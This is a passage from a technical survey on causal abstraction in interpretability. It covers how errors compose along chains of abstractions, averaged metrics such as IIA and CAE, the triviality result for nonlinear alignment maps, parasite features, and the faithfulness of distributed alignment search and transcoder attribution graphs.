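Tolerances that allow rare failures also add up. Beckers and colleagues define a measure of the probability, under the worst intervention, that the error is at least β. Suppose this probability is at most α₁ for an error of β₁ in the first link, and at most α₂ for an error of β₂ in the second. If nothing stretches the errors, the probability that the whole chain's error is at least β₁ + β₂ is at most α₁ + α₂. Each further link adds its own error tolerance and failure probability in the same way.

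### How coarsening can erase an error

The additive bound is only an upper limit, and the chain can have a smaller error than one of its links. If the middle model's total is always 2 too high, as in the earlier example, the error disappears when we keep only the parity. If the total is always 1 too high, the parity is wrong every time. The smaller error in the middle model causes the larger error in the top model because the top model distinguishes totals that differ by 1 but not totals that differ by 2.

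A second link can also undo the first link's error without coarsening anything. Zennaro and colleagues consider three models with the same binary variables, where the first and third have the same mechanism and the second has a different one. Both links have positive error, but the chain has zero error.

A model with a single variable that can take only one value has an interventional consistency error of zero for any network. An algorithm that searches for the abstraction with the smallest error may therefore return this empty model, as Zennaro and colleagues pointed out in 2022. They propose a penalty for lost information, measured by comparing the detailed model's distribution with the one reconstructed from the simpler model. In their lung cancer example, dropping the variable for environmental stress causes no abstraction error but an information loss of about 0.44.

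Errors in the last link are harder to erase than errors in the first. If every intervention on the middle model has a counterpart on the network, the triangle inequality also implies that the chain's error is at least ε₂ − K₂ε₁. For example, if the last link has an error of 0.2, the first has an error of 0.05 and K₂ = 1, the chain's error is between 0.15 and 0.25. A top model that fits the middle model badly therefore also fits the network badly, as long as the middle model is close to the network. If the first link has a large error, these bounds barely constrain the chain's error, which can then be determined only by testing the top model directly on the network.

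## Can accuracies measured on separate links be combined?

We can combine accuracies measured on separate links if researchers tested each link on the interventions that the links below pass up to it. The chain's failure rate is then at most the sum of the links' failure rates. Three links that are each 95% accurate therefore make a chain that is at least 85% accurate, but ten links at 90% guarantee nothing. If the tests used different interventions, a single link with a high measured accuracy can still make the whole chain inaccurate, because it may fail on exactly the interventions that the links below produce.

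Worst-case bounds avoid this problem by covering every allowed intervention, but interpretability researchers rarely have such bounds. They can't run every intervention on a large network, so they sample interventions and report an average.

### What an average depends on

Geiger and colleagues give a general definition that covers most of these averages. In an *approximate transformation*, the researcher chooses three things in addition to the state map and the intervention map:

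- a function that compares two states of the simpler model and returns a number
- a probability distribution over the interventions that ω translates
- a statistic, such as the mean, that summarizes the results of the comparison

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the mean of a function that returns 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, taken over a distribution the researcher chooses. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) likewise averages the error over interventions, with equal weights by default, and lets the modeller give more weight to interventions of particular interest.

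In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a detailed model adds two whole numbers and a simpler one works only with multiples of ten. If we round down, adding the numbers and then rounding gives a result 10 higher than rounding first and then adding whenever the units digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits, so the mean difference is 4.5. The median difference is 0 and the maximum is 10, so the simpler model can look perfect or poor depending on the statistic.

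Nothing in the definition guarantees that good scores compose, and each of the three choices can cause a failure:

- If the function ignores differences within a tolerance, both links can score perfectly while the chain exceeds the tolerance, as in the worst case.
- If the statistic is the median error, one link can be wrong on 40% of interventions and the next on a different 40%. Both have a median error of 0, but the chain can be wrong 80% of the time.
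- If the two links use different distributions, the second link's score may describe interventions that never arise in the chain.

### When failure rates add

Suppose researchers draw an intervention i on the network at random. Link 1 fails at i if the network's translated output differs from the middle model's output under ω₁(i). Link 2 fails at ω₁(i) if the middle model's translated output differs from the top model's output under ω₂(ω₁(i)). If neither link fails, the network's output, translated twice, equals the top model's output. Whenever the chain fails, at least one of the links has therefore failed, and

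failure rate of the chain ≤ failure rate of link 1 on i + failure rate of link 2 on ω₁(i).

The argument assumes that the top model's output can be translated from the middle model's output alone, as in the digit example. For the second term, link 2 must be tested on the middle-model interventions that link 1's test produces. For instance, transplanting L from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) corresponds to do(S = 9, c = 3), so link 2's test should draw this intervention as often as link 1's test produces it.

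For longer chains, we add one failure rate for each link. The table compares the resulting guarantee with two more optimistic calculations of how often every link is right:

| Links | Accuracy of each | Guaranteed | If the links fail independently | If all links fail on the same interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
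| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |

No better guarantee is possible from these figures alone. For example, a chain could contain ten altered copies of the middle model, where the first adds 1 to O when c = 0, the second adds 1 when c is 0 or 1, and so on, until the tenth adds 1 for every digit c. If c is a uniformly random digit, each copy agrees with the one before it on 90% of interventions. But the tenth copy's O is always 1 too high, so its accuracy on the original model is zero.

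Multiplying the accuracies gives 35% for ten links, but this is justified only if a link's accuracy stays the same on the interventions where all the earlier links are right, which researchers would have to argue for in each case. The product is too low if the links' failures have a common cause, such as an unusual kind of input, as they often do, and too high if the links fail on different interventions, as the ten copies do. Pîslar and colleagues found that a network represents different quantities for different inputs, which is a reason to expect failures to cluster, but the clusters of two links may not coincide.

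A researcher who kept the network's outputs from testing link 1 can measure the chain's accuracy directly on the same sample, without running the network again. They translate each sampled intervention twice, run the top model and compare the result with the stored output. The bound is useful when only the separate accuracies are available, for example because different groups published them.

### Links tested on different interventions

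Suppose the top model keeps the exact values of S and c, and predicts whether O is odd, but gets the answer wrong whenever S = 18. If a and b are uniformly random digits, S is 18 only when both are 9, so the top model scores 99% on the middle model. Suppose also that researchers tested the link from the network to the middle model only with source inputs where a = b = 9, and it scored 100%. The chain's accuracy is 0% on the interventions from that test, even though adding the failure rates of 0% and 1% suggests it is at least 99% accurate.

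If we know both distributions, we can bound link 2's failure rate in the chain. For each intervention on the middle model, we divide the probability that link 1 passes it up by the probability that link 2's test draws it. If the largest of these ratios is r, link 2's failure rate on the interventions passed up is at most r times the measured rate. In the example, r is 100 and the measured rate is 1%, so the bound is 100%, which is also the actual failure rate in the chain.

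In a less extreme case, researchers set S to each of its 19 values equally often. S = 18 is then about 5.3 times as likely as with random digits, so the correction raises the possible failure rate from 1% to 5.3%, which is also the true rate. The corrected limit can also be far above the true rate. If the test of link 2 uses the 19 values equally often and the chain uses random digits, the largest ratio is 1.9, at S = 9. The correction then turns a measured failure rate of 5.3% into a limit of 10%, although the true rate is 1%.

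Publishing link 2's results separately for each value of S would remove this slack, because anyone could then reweight them for a new distribution. If the test never sampled some of the interventions that link 1 passes up to link 2, the ratio is infinite, and it is safest to count those interventions as failures.

If we know only the ratios between neighbouring links, we multiply them along the chain. With three links that each fail 5% of the time and a largest ratio of 2 at each step, the chain's failure rate is at most 5% + 10% + 20% = 35%. Mismatched tests give the most weight to late errors, unlike stretching, which gave the most weight to early errors in the worst-case bounds.

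### An averaged error that composes

Méloux and colleagues propose the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE), the average distance between the simple model's result and the detailed model's translated result. The bottom-up version samples interventions on the detailed model and translates them to the simple model. The top-down version samples interventions on the simple model and randomly chooses how to carry out each one on the detailed model. If one version is zero, so is the other, but otherwise they can differ because they weight interventions differently.

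They prove that the CAE of a chain is at most the sum of the CAEs of its links, provided that the distance is total variation and the tests are compatible. If the first link has no error, the chain's error equals the second link's. For deterministic models, total variation is 0 when two states agree and 1 when they don't, so the CAE is a failure rate. Their result is then the same as the agreement bound, for whichever variables the researcher compares.

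In the bottom-up version, compatibility means that link 2's test uses exactly the distribution that link 1 passes up. In the top-down version, we choose a parity, then a matching value of S, then a vector at L that represents this value, and the frequencies at each stage must match those in the separate tests. Méloux and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that all tests draw uniformly and every simple value corresponds to the same number of detailed values.

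The digit example already violates this condition. Of the 19 values of S, ten are even and nine are odd, so choosing a parity first makes each odd value 19/18 times as likely as in a uniform test of S. That difference hardly matters, but the next stage has a larger one. If each of the 100 pairs (a, b) has its own vector at L, S = 9 accounts for ten of the 50 vectors that represent odd numbers. A direct test of the parity model that draws uniformly from these 50 vectors would use S = 9 in 20% of cases, while a test that first chose an odd value of S would use it in 11%. The sum of the link errors then bounds a different average from the one that the direct test measures.

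For the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, they show that if no outcome's probability differs too much between two of the distributions, an extra term appears that is proportional to the square root of the last link's error. They conclude that a chain of good links is still good. But the square root of a small error is much larger than the error itself. If the last link has a KL error of 0.01 and no probability differs by more than a factor of e (about 2.7), the extra term can reach 0.14, which is 14 times that error.

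### How well the averaged error detects bad models

The benchmark used to test the CAE contains ten systems, including simulated gases, predators and prey, logic circuits and a small transformer, each with a known valid abstraction and some invalid ones. Méloux and colleagues compared more than 30 metrics and found that only causal ones reliably separated valid from invalid models. The CAE was the only metric to detect all six subtle errors in their controlled cases.

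Part of the CAE's advantage is that it also perturbs the variables that the alignment drops. In one of the controlled cases, the output is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of two dropped variables, a and b, is 1. The second condition never affects the output in normal runs because a and b are equal. A version of the CAE that leaves dropped variables alone misses this dependence, and in another case it misses a hidden common cause. The evidence for this advantage comes mostly from the controlled cases, because most of the ten systems have no dropped variables.

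This test can have the same drawback in a chain as the strict definitions of abstraction, because it penalizes the parity model if overwriting a changes S. In the benchmark, the researchers label many intermediate components "internal" and exempt them.

IIA also misses a controlled error that rescales an intermediate variable. The detailed model computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, and the model meant to be invalid computes m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Transplanting m from another input changes z in the same way in both. The second model is wrong if m must keep its numerical value, but it is an exact transformation if the state map multiplies m by 1.5. When comparing scores, it matters that IIA allows such relabelling, because it uses the high-level model to determine which value each transplanted vector represents, while the CAE uses a map fixed in advance.

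About 30 sampled interventions were enough for the CAE to distinguish valid from invalid models in most systems. To see how this number grows, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, for lists of 2 to 15 numbers. The wrong high-level model made a mistake only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting the mistake 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. They infer that the number of interventions needed depends on how rare an error is, regardless of the size of the network.

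Rare errors are therefore easy to miss. If tests of the top model fail only at S = 18, 30 random inputs will show no failure 74% of the time, and finding one with 95% probability takes about 300 inputs. At 95% confidence, 30 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. For three links with 30 clean tests each, these limits add up to 28.5%, so we can guarantee only 71.5% accuracy for the chain, and our confidence that all three limits hold drops to 85% or more.

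Guaranteeing 95% accuracy for the chain in this way takes 179 tests without a failure on each link, because each link may use only a third of the 5% error allowance. Testing the last model directly on the network takes 59. If researchers can check the upper links exhaustively, as with the 190 combinations of S and c for the parity model, the first link can use the whole allowance and also needs only 59.

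### Sorting inputs by whether the explanation works

An accuracy of 80% could mean that an explanation fails at random or that it fails on one kind of input and works perfectly on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a method for telling these cases apart. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if transplants between them succeed in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

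They tested the method on three tasks:

| Task and network | Hypothesis | Overall result | Result after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a logical formula, GPT-2 small | one location stores the final answer | IIA about 78% | two groups, each with high IIA |
| Finding who filled a container, among ten people, Gemma-2-2B | the network looks up the person's position in the list | 24% of pairs connected | IIA of 90% or 98% in the group, depending on the classifier |
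| Recalling the language of a city, Llama-3.1-8B | one part of the activations stores the language | IIA 14.3% | IIA about 98% for English-speaking and for Spanish-speaking cities |

In the logic task, the answer is true if o₁ and o₂ are both true or if o₃ is true. The two groups differ in whether o₁ and o₂ are both true, which suggests that the location actually stores o₃. The overall score also fits this, since a location that stores exactly o₃ should have an IIA of about 81% if the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time. Li and colleagues started from a hypothesis that contained only the answer and reached the intermediate steps of the formula by applying the method again.

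High accuracy within a group can be uninformative, though. When researchers transplant the language from one English-speaking city to another, the correct answer is English both before and after, so the transplant would pass even if it had no effect. The same is true of the logic group in which o₁ and o₂ are both true, where the answer is always true. The result on people and containers is stronger because the classifier that uses only list positions selects the first three positions and the last, so the correct answer usually changes with the transplant.

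If each link in a chain holds only on its own region of inputs, the links together support the last model at most on the overlap of those regions. An input is in the overlap if it lies in link 1's region and its translation lies in link 2's. If the regions contain 70% and 60% of the inputs, the overlap contains between 30% and 60%. An intervention is covered only if its base and source both lie in the overlap, so coverage is between 9% and 36% of pairs. With three regions of 60% each, the overlap may be empty.

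Suppose, for example, that a further simplification of the position hypothesis worked only for people in the first half of the list. The region where it works would overlap with the region where the first link works in three of the ten positions. If all positions are equally common, the overlap covers 30% of inputs and 9% of pairs. A link that is exact everywhere, such as the one from the middle model to the parities, does not reduce coverage.

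The accuracy within each region can also differ in the overlap. If the overlap contains half the inputs of a region, it contains a quarter of the region's pairs. A failure rate of 2% in the region could then be as high as 8% in the overlap, by the same correction as for mismatched tests. If this holds for both links, the chain's guaranteed accuracy in the overlap is 84%. Researchers should also check that the high-level variables still vary there. If every input in the overlap had an even S, researchers could not learn from a perfect score how the parity of S affects the output.

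Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable, and they expect that interacting variables and accumulated approximation error may make large groups hard to find. Both problems are more likely in a long chain. Even so, reporting the region along with the accuracy is more useful for later links than reporting one average over all inputs, because the region shows which interventions a later test should cover.

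### Preparing for a change of distribution

Researchers can also look for a model that works under many distributions at once. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* requires the two routes to agree under all distributions over inputs and noise that belong to a chosen set, which is stricter than exactness and looser than uniformity. Its learning method chooses the state map with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. The method applies to models with additive noise and linear state maps, so it doesn't directly cover a translation from activations to digits.

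In the digit example, uniformly random digits are about 7.5 away from inputs where a and b are always 9, on the distance that the method uses. No distribution over two digits is farther away, so a guarantee whose radius includes this case covers every distribution, and its requirement becomes as strict as uniformity. A radius of 1.7 includes the distribution in which 5% of the inputs are replaced with a = b = 9. On that distribution, the failure rate of the model that fails at S = 18 rises from 1% to about 6%.

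A limit of this kind for link 2 could be used in a chain as long as the inputs that link 1 passes up stay within the radius. However, the worst case covers only changes in the distribution of inputs and noise. The method still averages over interventions with fixed weights, so the limit is no longer guaranteed if an experimenter sets S to 18 more often.

The exact version of the definition also fits chains poorly. It requires every distribution for the detailed model to agree with every distribution for the simple one, which is possible only if all the detailed distributions are the same after translation. In a chain, the middle model's inputs should change when the network's inputs do, as Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformations allow.

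## Does a chain of simple alignment maps stay simple?

A chain of simple alignment maps stays simple only if composing two maps of the allowed kind gives another map of that kind. This holds for group assignments, rotations and linear maps. It fails for linear maps with value merges between them, and a few such links in a row can compute as much as a small neural network. This matters because an abstraction is informative about a network only if the network does the computing. A flexible enough map can do the computing itself, and the high-level model then describes the map.

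### How an alignment map can compute

An *alignment map* φ is a one-to-one recoding of a layer's activations. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter applies φ to the layer's activations in a base run and a source run, replaces some of the base run's new coordinates with the source run's, and decodes the result with φ⁻¹ before the base run continues.

Suppose the location L consists of three neurons, each holding a copy of one digit, and the next layer adds all three digits at once. This network never computes a + b. But we can rotate the coordinates of L so that one axis points in the direction in which a and b grow equally, which makes the position along that axis proportional to a + b. Transplanting this position from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) changes the first two neurons to 4 and 5, and the network outputs 12, as the middle model predicts. Every other transplant succeeds too,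 so the middle model abstracts this network, although the rotation does the first addition. The same kind of rotation applied to b and c would support the rival model that adds b and c first.

Suppose the next layer is instead a lookup table that returns the correct sum if all three neurons are close to whole digits and 0 otherwise. Transplanting a + b = 18 into (1, 2, 3) changes the first two neurons to 8.5 and 9.5, so the table returns 0 and the test fails. A more flexible map could make the test pass by decoding the same transplant to a vector close to (9, 9, 3), for which the table returns the correct sum, 21.

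### Any algorithm on almost any network

This rescue works in general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any one-to-one map, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, at every layer.
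- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that makes the network produce it without a tie.
- The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a matching order, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

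The proof constructs φ in two steps. First, it recodes the activations that occur in ordinary runs so that any two of them differ in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the value of any variable can be read from its own coordinate. Second, it handles transplants, which mix coordinates from different runs into combinations that no ordinary run produces. The first step leaves φ⁻¹ undefined on these combinations, so the proof can map each one to an activation vector for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists. Because networks are continuous, a whole region around it also works, so an unused vector is always available.

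For the digit network and the single variable S, the second step amounts to a table that contains the algorithm's answers, with up to 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues themselves describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

The unrestricted relation still composes, since one-to-one maps compose to one-to-one maps. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* builds composition into the definition by treating a network as an implementation of an algorithm if an arrow leads from one to the other in a category of causal models. But under the theorem's conditions, any model that gives the right answers abstracts the network, whether or not the links in the chain hold. A failed link is also uninformative, because a top model that gives the right answers but fails on interventions in an exact middle model can still succeed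 on the network through a map that bypasses the middle model.

### Can training find such maps?

An existence proof doesn't show that these maps can be found in practice, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained three kinds of map and compared their IIA. The simplest left the neurons unchanged, the second was linear (a rotation, with reflections allowed), and the third was a reversible neural network (RevNet), which computes a one-to-one function.

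In their first task, a small network learned to decide, with over 99% accuracy, whether the first two of four vectors were equal exactly when the last two were. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers, but its IIA fell substantially at the third layer. With RevNets, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. A researcher using only linear maps would have concluded that the equalities are available in early layers but not late ones, which the results with the stronger maps don't support. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA. An algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, which the researchers attribute to their RevNets being too small.

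The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with every model. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

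The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training. A four-layer RevNet's IIA dipped at step 1,000, and RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. Whether IIA tracked what the model had learned therefore depended on the map's depth. Composing maps adds depth, so two four-layer links make one eight-layer map.

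### Which restrictions survive composition?

| Restriction on each link | Survives? | What a chain can reach |
|---|---|---|
| each variable has its own group of neurons | yes | the same, with larger groups |
| rotations and reflections | yes | rotations and reflections |
| invertible linear maps | yes | invertible linear maps |
| either a rotation or reflection, or a rescaling of single coordinates | no | every invertible linear map |
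| linear map, then thresholds | no | networks of threshold units |
| RevNet with a fixed number of layers | no | deeper RevNets |
| any one-to-one map | yes | any one-to-one map |

Even when composing maps gives a map of the same kind, the result can exceed the size limit set for each link. If each variable may use at most four variables of the model below, a variable at the top of a two-link chain may use up to 16 neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that IIA rises with the number of coordinates per variable, so a limit on each link doesn't keep the test equally strict as the chain gets longer.

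The fourth row follows from the singular value decomposition, which expresses any invertible linear map as a rotation or reflection, then a rescaling of each coordinate, then another rotation or reflection. Rescaling on its own only changes units, but between two rotations it changes which directions an experimenter can move independently.

Value merges add more power. Suppose a layer holds the parity p of S and the parity q of c, each as 0 or 1, and the network combines them only later. The first link recodes (p, q) as (p + q, 2p + 3q), which is an invertible linear map, and applies a threshold to each coordinate. The second link subtracts one result from the other:

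| p | q | p + q ≥ 1 | 2p + 3q ≥ 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference is the parity of O. No single link of this kind could compute parity, because if a weighted sum of p and q reaches a positive threshold when either is on alone, it also reaches it when both are on. With enough spare neurons to hold more thresholds, two links can compute any function of any number of bits. Each link would pass a test that allows only linear maps and thresholds, yet the chain would map the layer to a result that the network has not yet computed.

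Here the chain is exact only for transplants that replace both neurons, and those show little more than that the output depends on this layer. Transplanting p + q alone would give the neurons values that ordinary runs never produce. A researcher who required each middle variable to pass its own transplants would probably notice the problem.

Recoding between links also breaks the normal form, which puts the value merge last. Suppose p is 1 when an activation x is positive and 0 otherwise, and q is defined the same way from an activation y. The sum p + q is linear in p and q but not in x and y, so we can't move the recoding before the value merge and keep the recoding linear.

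### Are linear maps restrictive enough?

Composing linear maps gives another linear map, so a natural policy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can still introduce a variable that the network doesn't have. They consider a layer with two unrelated directions. Activations along one, the *discriminative direction*, differ according to some feature of the input. Moving activations along the other, the *steering direction*, changes the output. A linear map can link the two, so that transplanting the feature moves the activations along the steering direction. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

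For example, let u be −1 for sentences with a masculine subject and 1 for those with a feminine one, and let the network choose a plural verb when a second coordinate s exceeds 3. All the sentences are singular, with s = 0. The map sends (u, s) to (u, s − 2u). Transplanting the first new coordinate from a feminine to a masculine sentence raises u by 2. To keep the second new coordinate fixed, s must rise by 4, which makes the verb plural. The transplants make it look as if gender controls the number of the verb, although the network never uses u to choose it.

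A rotation can do this only to a limited extent. If the two directions are perpendicular, transplanting one rotated coordinate can move s by at most half the difference in u. That is at most 1 here, which is too little to reach 3. With linear maps, the factor of 2 in the example could be any number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the discriminative direction, relative to the distance the steering has to cover. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

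Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates all the coordinates and then applies an invertible linear map to just two of them, so it is a chain of two simple steps. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had some effect but couldn't align the features consistently.

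In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps found a "carry" variable for two-digit addition, which an interpretability benchmark had proposed as a plausible part of the model's algorithm. Transplanting it from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. These transplants worked, whereas rotations had failed to find the variable. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly needs these dimensions for addition, though the researchers caution that language models can compensate for removed parts.

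### Replies to the triviality result

One reply is to fix the class of allowed maps before looking at the results and apply that restriction to the whole chain. This rules out both the XOR-like construction with p and q and the chain of RevNets, but researchers still have to choose the class. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. An older debate about classifiers trained to read information from activations left the same question unsettled.

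Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly when they wrote *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They do cite small recurrent networks that store symbols this way, so linear alignment maps can miss variables that a network does store.

Requiring the whole chain to belong to one simple class can also reject sound explanations. Suppose L stores S along a single direction, with equal spacing between its 19 values. The parity of S then alternates along that direction, so a single threshold gets at most 10 of the 19 values right, and the parity model fails the test even if the network computes S perfectly. A fairer test combines all the links that recode activations into one map and requires only that map to belong to the class. It allows any exact merge of values in a middle model whose variables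 have passed their own transplant tests, so the step from S to its parity needs no justification in terms of activations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality result and reply differently. They define implementation relative to a class of one-to-one translations, and illustrate how permissive this definition is with two circuits for the equality task. The first circuit computes both equalities and compares them. The second computes the first equality and the final answer, but never the second equality. Comparing its two values recovers the second equality, and this recoding is one-to-one, so the second circuit implements the first if the class allows the recoding. They keep the definition because it still gives an experimenter full control over the system in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They think good explanations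 predict what a system does on new inputs. For example, a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two equalities should also solve it with arrows.

They also point out that Sutter, Minder and colleagues had trouble learning the maps even with RevNets. That trouble was limited to the algorithm that copies the first vector. RevNets easily learned the maps for the other algorithms, so the difficulty of training offers limited protection.

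Testing on new inputs is stricter, provided they are new in the right way. On untrained language models, IIA was near-perfect for held-out sentences but low when the test sentences used names absent from training, so the map had apparently learned something about particular names. Parasite features are harder to catch this way, since both of those maps also worked on held-out test data. If the two directions exist for every input, new inputs won't expose them. Removing the dimensions, as in the addition experiment, is a better check.

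Finite tests can't show that an abstraction holds on untested inputs, either. A comment under a LessWrong post on a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability points out that for any abstraction valid on some inputs, we can construct another detailed model that behaves the same on those inputs but breaks the abstraction on a larger set. Generalising therefore requires an assumption about what kind of system the network is.

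Chains also make held-out testing harder because a test input must be new to every link that involved training. If three groups each train a map on a random 80% of the same inputs, only 0.8% of the inputs are new to all three, which is about eight of the 1,000 inputs for the digit network. Researchers who expect others to build on their link can avoid this by publishing which inputs they held out, so that later groups can hold out the same ones.

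## Do the chains used in interpretability inherit faithfulness?

A chain inherits the faithfulness of its links only if researchers test the links on the same interventions and use error measures that combine. Distributed alignment search, which looks for a high-level variable along directions in a network's activations, meets this standard because one of its two links is provably exact. Attribution graphs, which describe a network through sparse features and then through groups of features, don't meet it yet because their exact link covers only a single run without interventions. When researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, the interpretation's accuracy about outputs carries over to the network, but its accuracy about intermediate steps may not.

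### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search to find quantities that a network spreads over many neurons. The method trains a rotation of a layer's activations until some of the rotated coordinates behave like a variable in the high-level model. The chain goes from the network to the same network in rotated coordinates, then to the high-level model.

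Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network in which replacing one input's value in the hidden layer requires undoing a rotation. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its hidden neurons, Y₁ and Y₂, hold the two inputs rotated by 20°, and the output neuron undoes the rotation and checks whether the inputs add up to exactly 2. On (0, 1), the hidden neurons are 0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 1.28 and 0.60. Copying Y₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives a sum of 2.2, so the output stays at 0. It would change to 1 if Y₁ stored x₁. If an experimenter instead undoes the rotation, replaces the first coordinate with its value from (1, 1), and rotates the result again, the neurons become 1.28 and 0.60, and the output is 1.

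A rotation is one-to-one and onto, and any such change of coordinates is an exact transformation. Geiger and colleagues prove this (their Theorem 30) by building a new model whose mechanisms decode a state, apply the original mechanisms and encode the result. Encoding and decoding cancel wherever they meet, so any intervention on the new coordinates gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention in the original model and then encoding. Because the proof works for any rotation, even a random one, exactness here is no evidence that the coordinates represent anything. That evidence has to come entirely from the match with the high-level model.

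Researchers measure this match by transplanting rotated coordinates in the original network. The resulting interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) already describes the whole chain, so there is nothing left to combine. Geiger and colleagues report that the method succeeded on a network trained on their task about pairs of shapes. The three-step algorithm was not apparent from the trained weights, but after a learned rotation it was a constructive abstraction of the network.

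We can also extend the chain at the top. If we use a rotation to find S in the digit network with an IIA of 95%, the parity model agrees with the network on at least 95% of the same transplants, because it is an exact abstraction of the middle model.

Training chooses the rotation to raise this score, so the score is a test only when measured on new inputs. The rotation is also fitted to one variable, so a researcher who proposes a different variable generally has to train another rotation.

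### Replacing a network with sparse features

Distributed alignment search can only test variables that a researcher has already proposed. Sparse-feature methods look for the variables first and interpret them afterwards, which makes the chain longer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies such a method to Anthropic's language models, mainly an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

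These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLPs. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. About 88 features are active at each position. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

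An *attribution graph* then shows which features influenced which others on one prompt, and how they led to the output. The researchers prune the graph and group similar features by hand into *supernodes*, such as "Digital" or "say a sport". They tested the steps as follows:

| Step | What they compared | Interventions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network to replacement model | most likely next token | none | same on 50% of prompts |
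| Network to local replacement model | activations and outputs on one prompt | none | identical by construction |
| Network to local replacement model | responses to a disturbance | changes at one position, with attention fixed | similar one layer later, then increasingly different |
| Full graph to pruned graph | influence on the output, within the graph | none | about 20% less behaviour explained |
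| Pruned graph to supernodes | no measurement | none | readers judge for themselves |
| Network to supernodes | effects of suppressing a supernode | a few case studies, with attention fixed | mostly as the graph predicts |

The *replacement model* swaps every MLP for the transcoder's approximation of it. It predicts the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the network on 50% of prompts, a figure that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still cites. The researchers kept only prompts on which the network is right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easy ones. Even so, 50% is low given that the transcoder's normalized error averages only about 11.5% per layer.

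One reason is that errors compound across layers. Another is that the transcoder was trained on the original network's activations, but each layer of the replacement model receives activations that earlier errors have changed. This is the problem of mismatched tests from the section on separate accuracies, because the 11.5% figure was measured on inputs that the chain itself doesn't produce.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes *reconstruction*, how well a transcoder imitates each MLP, from *replacement*, how well the model works when transcoders replace all its MLPs. Its training method targets both by penalizing errors at each layer and differences between the predictions of the original and replacement models. According to the paper, a perturbation should have the same effect in the replacement model as in the original, which is the exactness condition.

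The gap between the two also appears in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier still performed close to its baseline when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, on 512 prompts. The new images kept the composition and object placement but differed in textures and other fine details. These comparisons of ordinary runs don't show whether the original and replacement models would respond to an intervention in the same way.

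### Exact on one prompt

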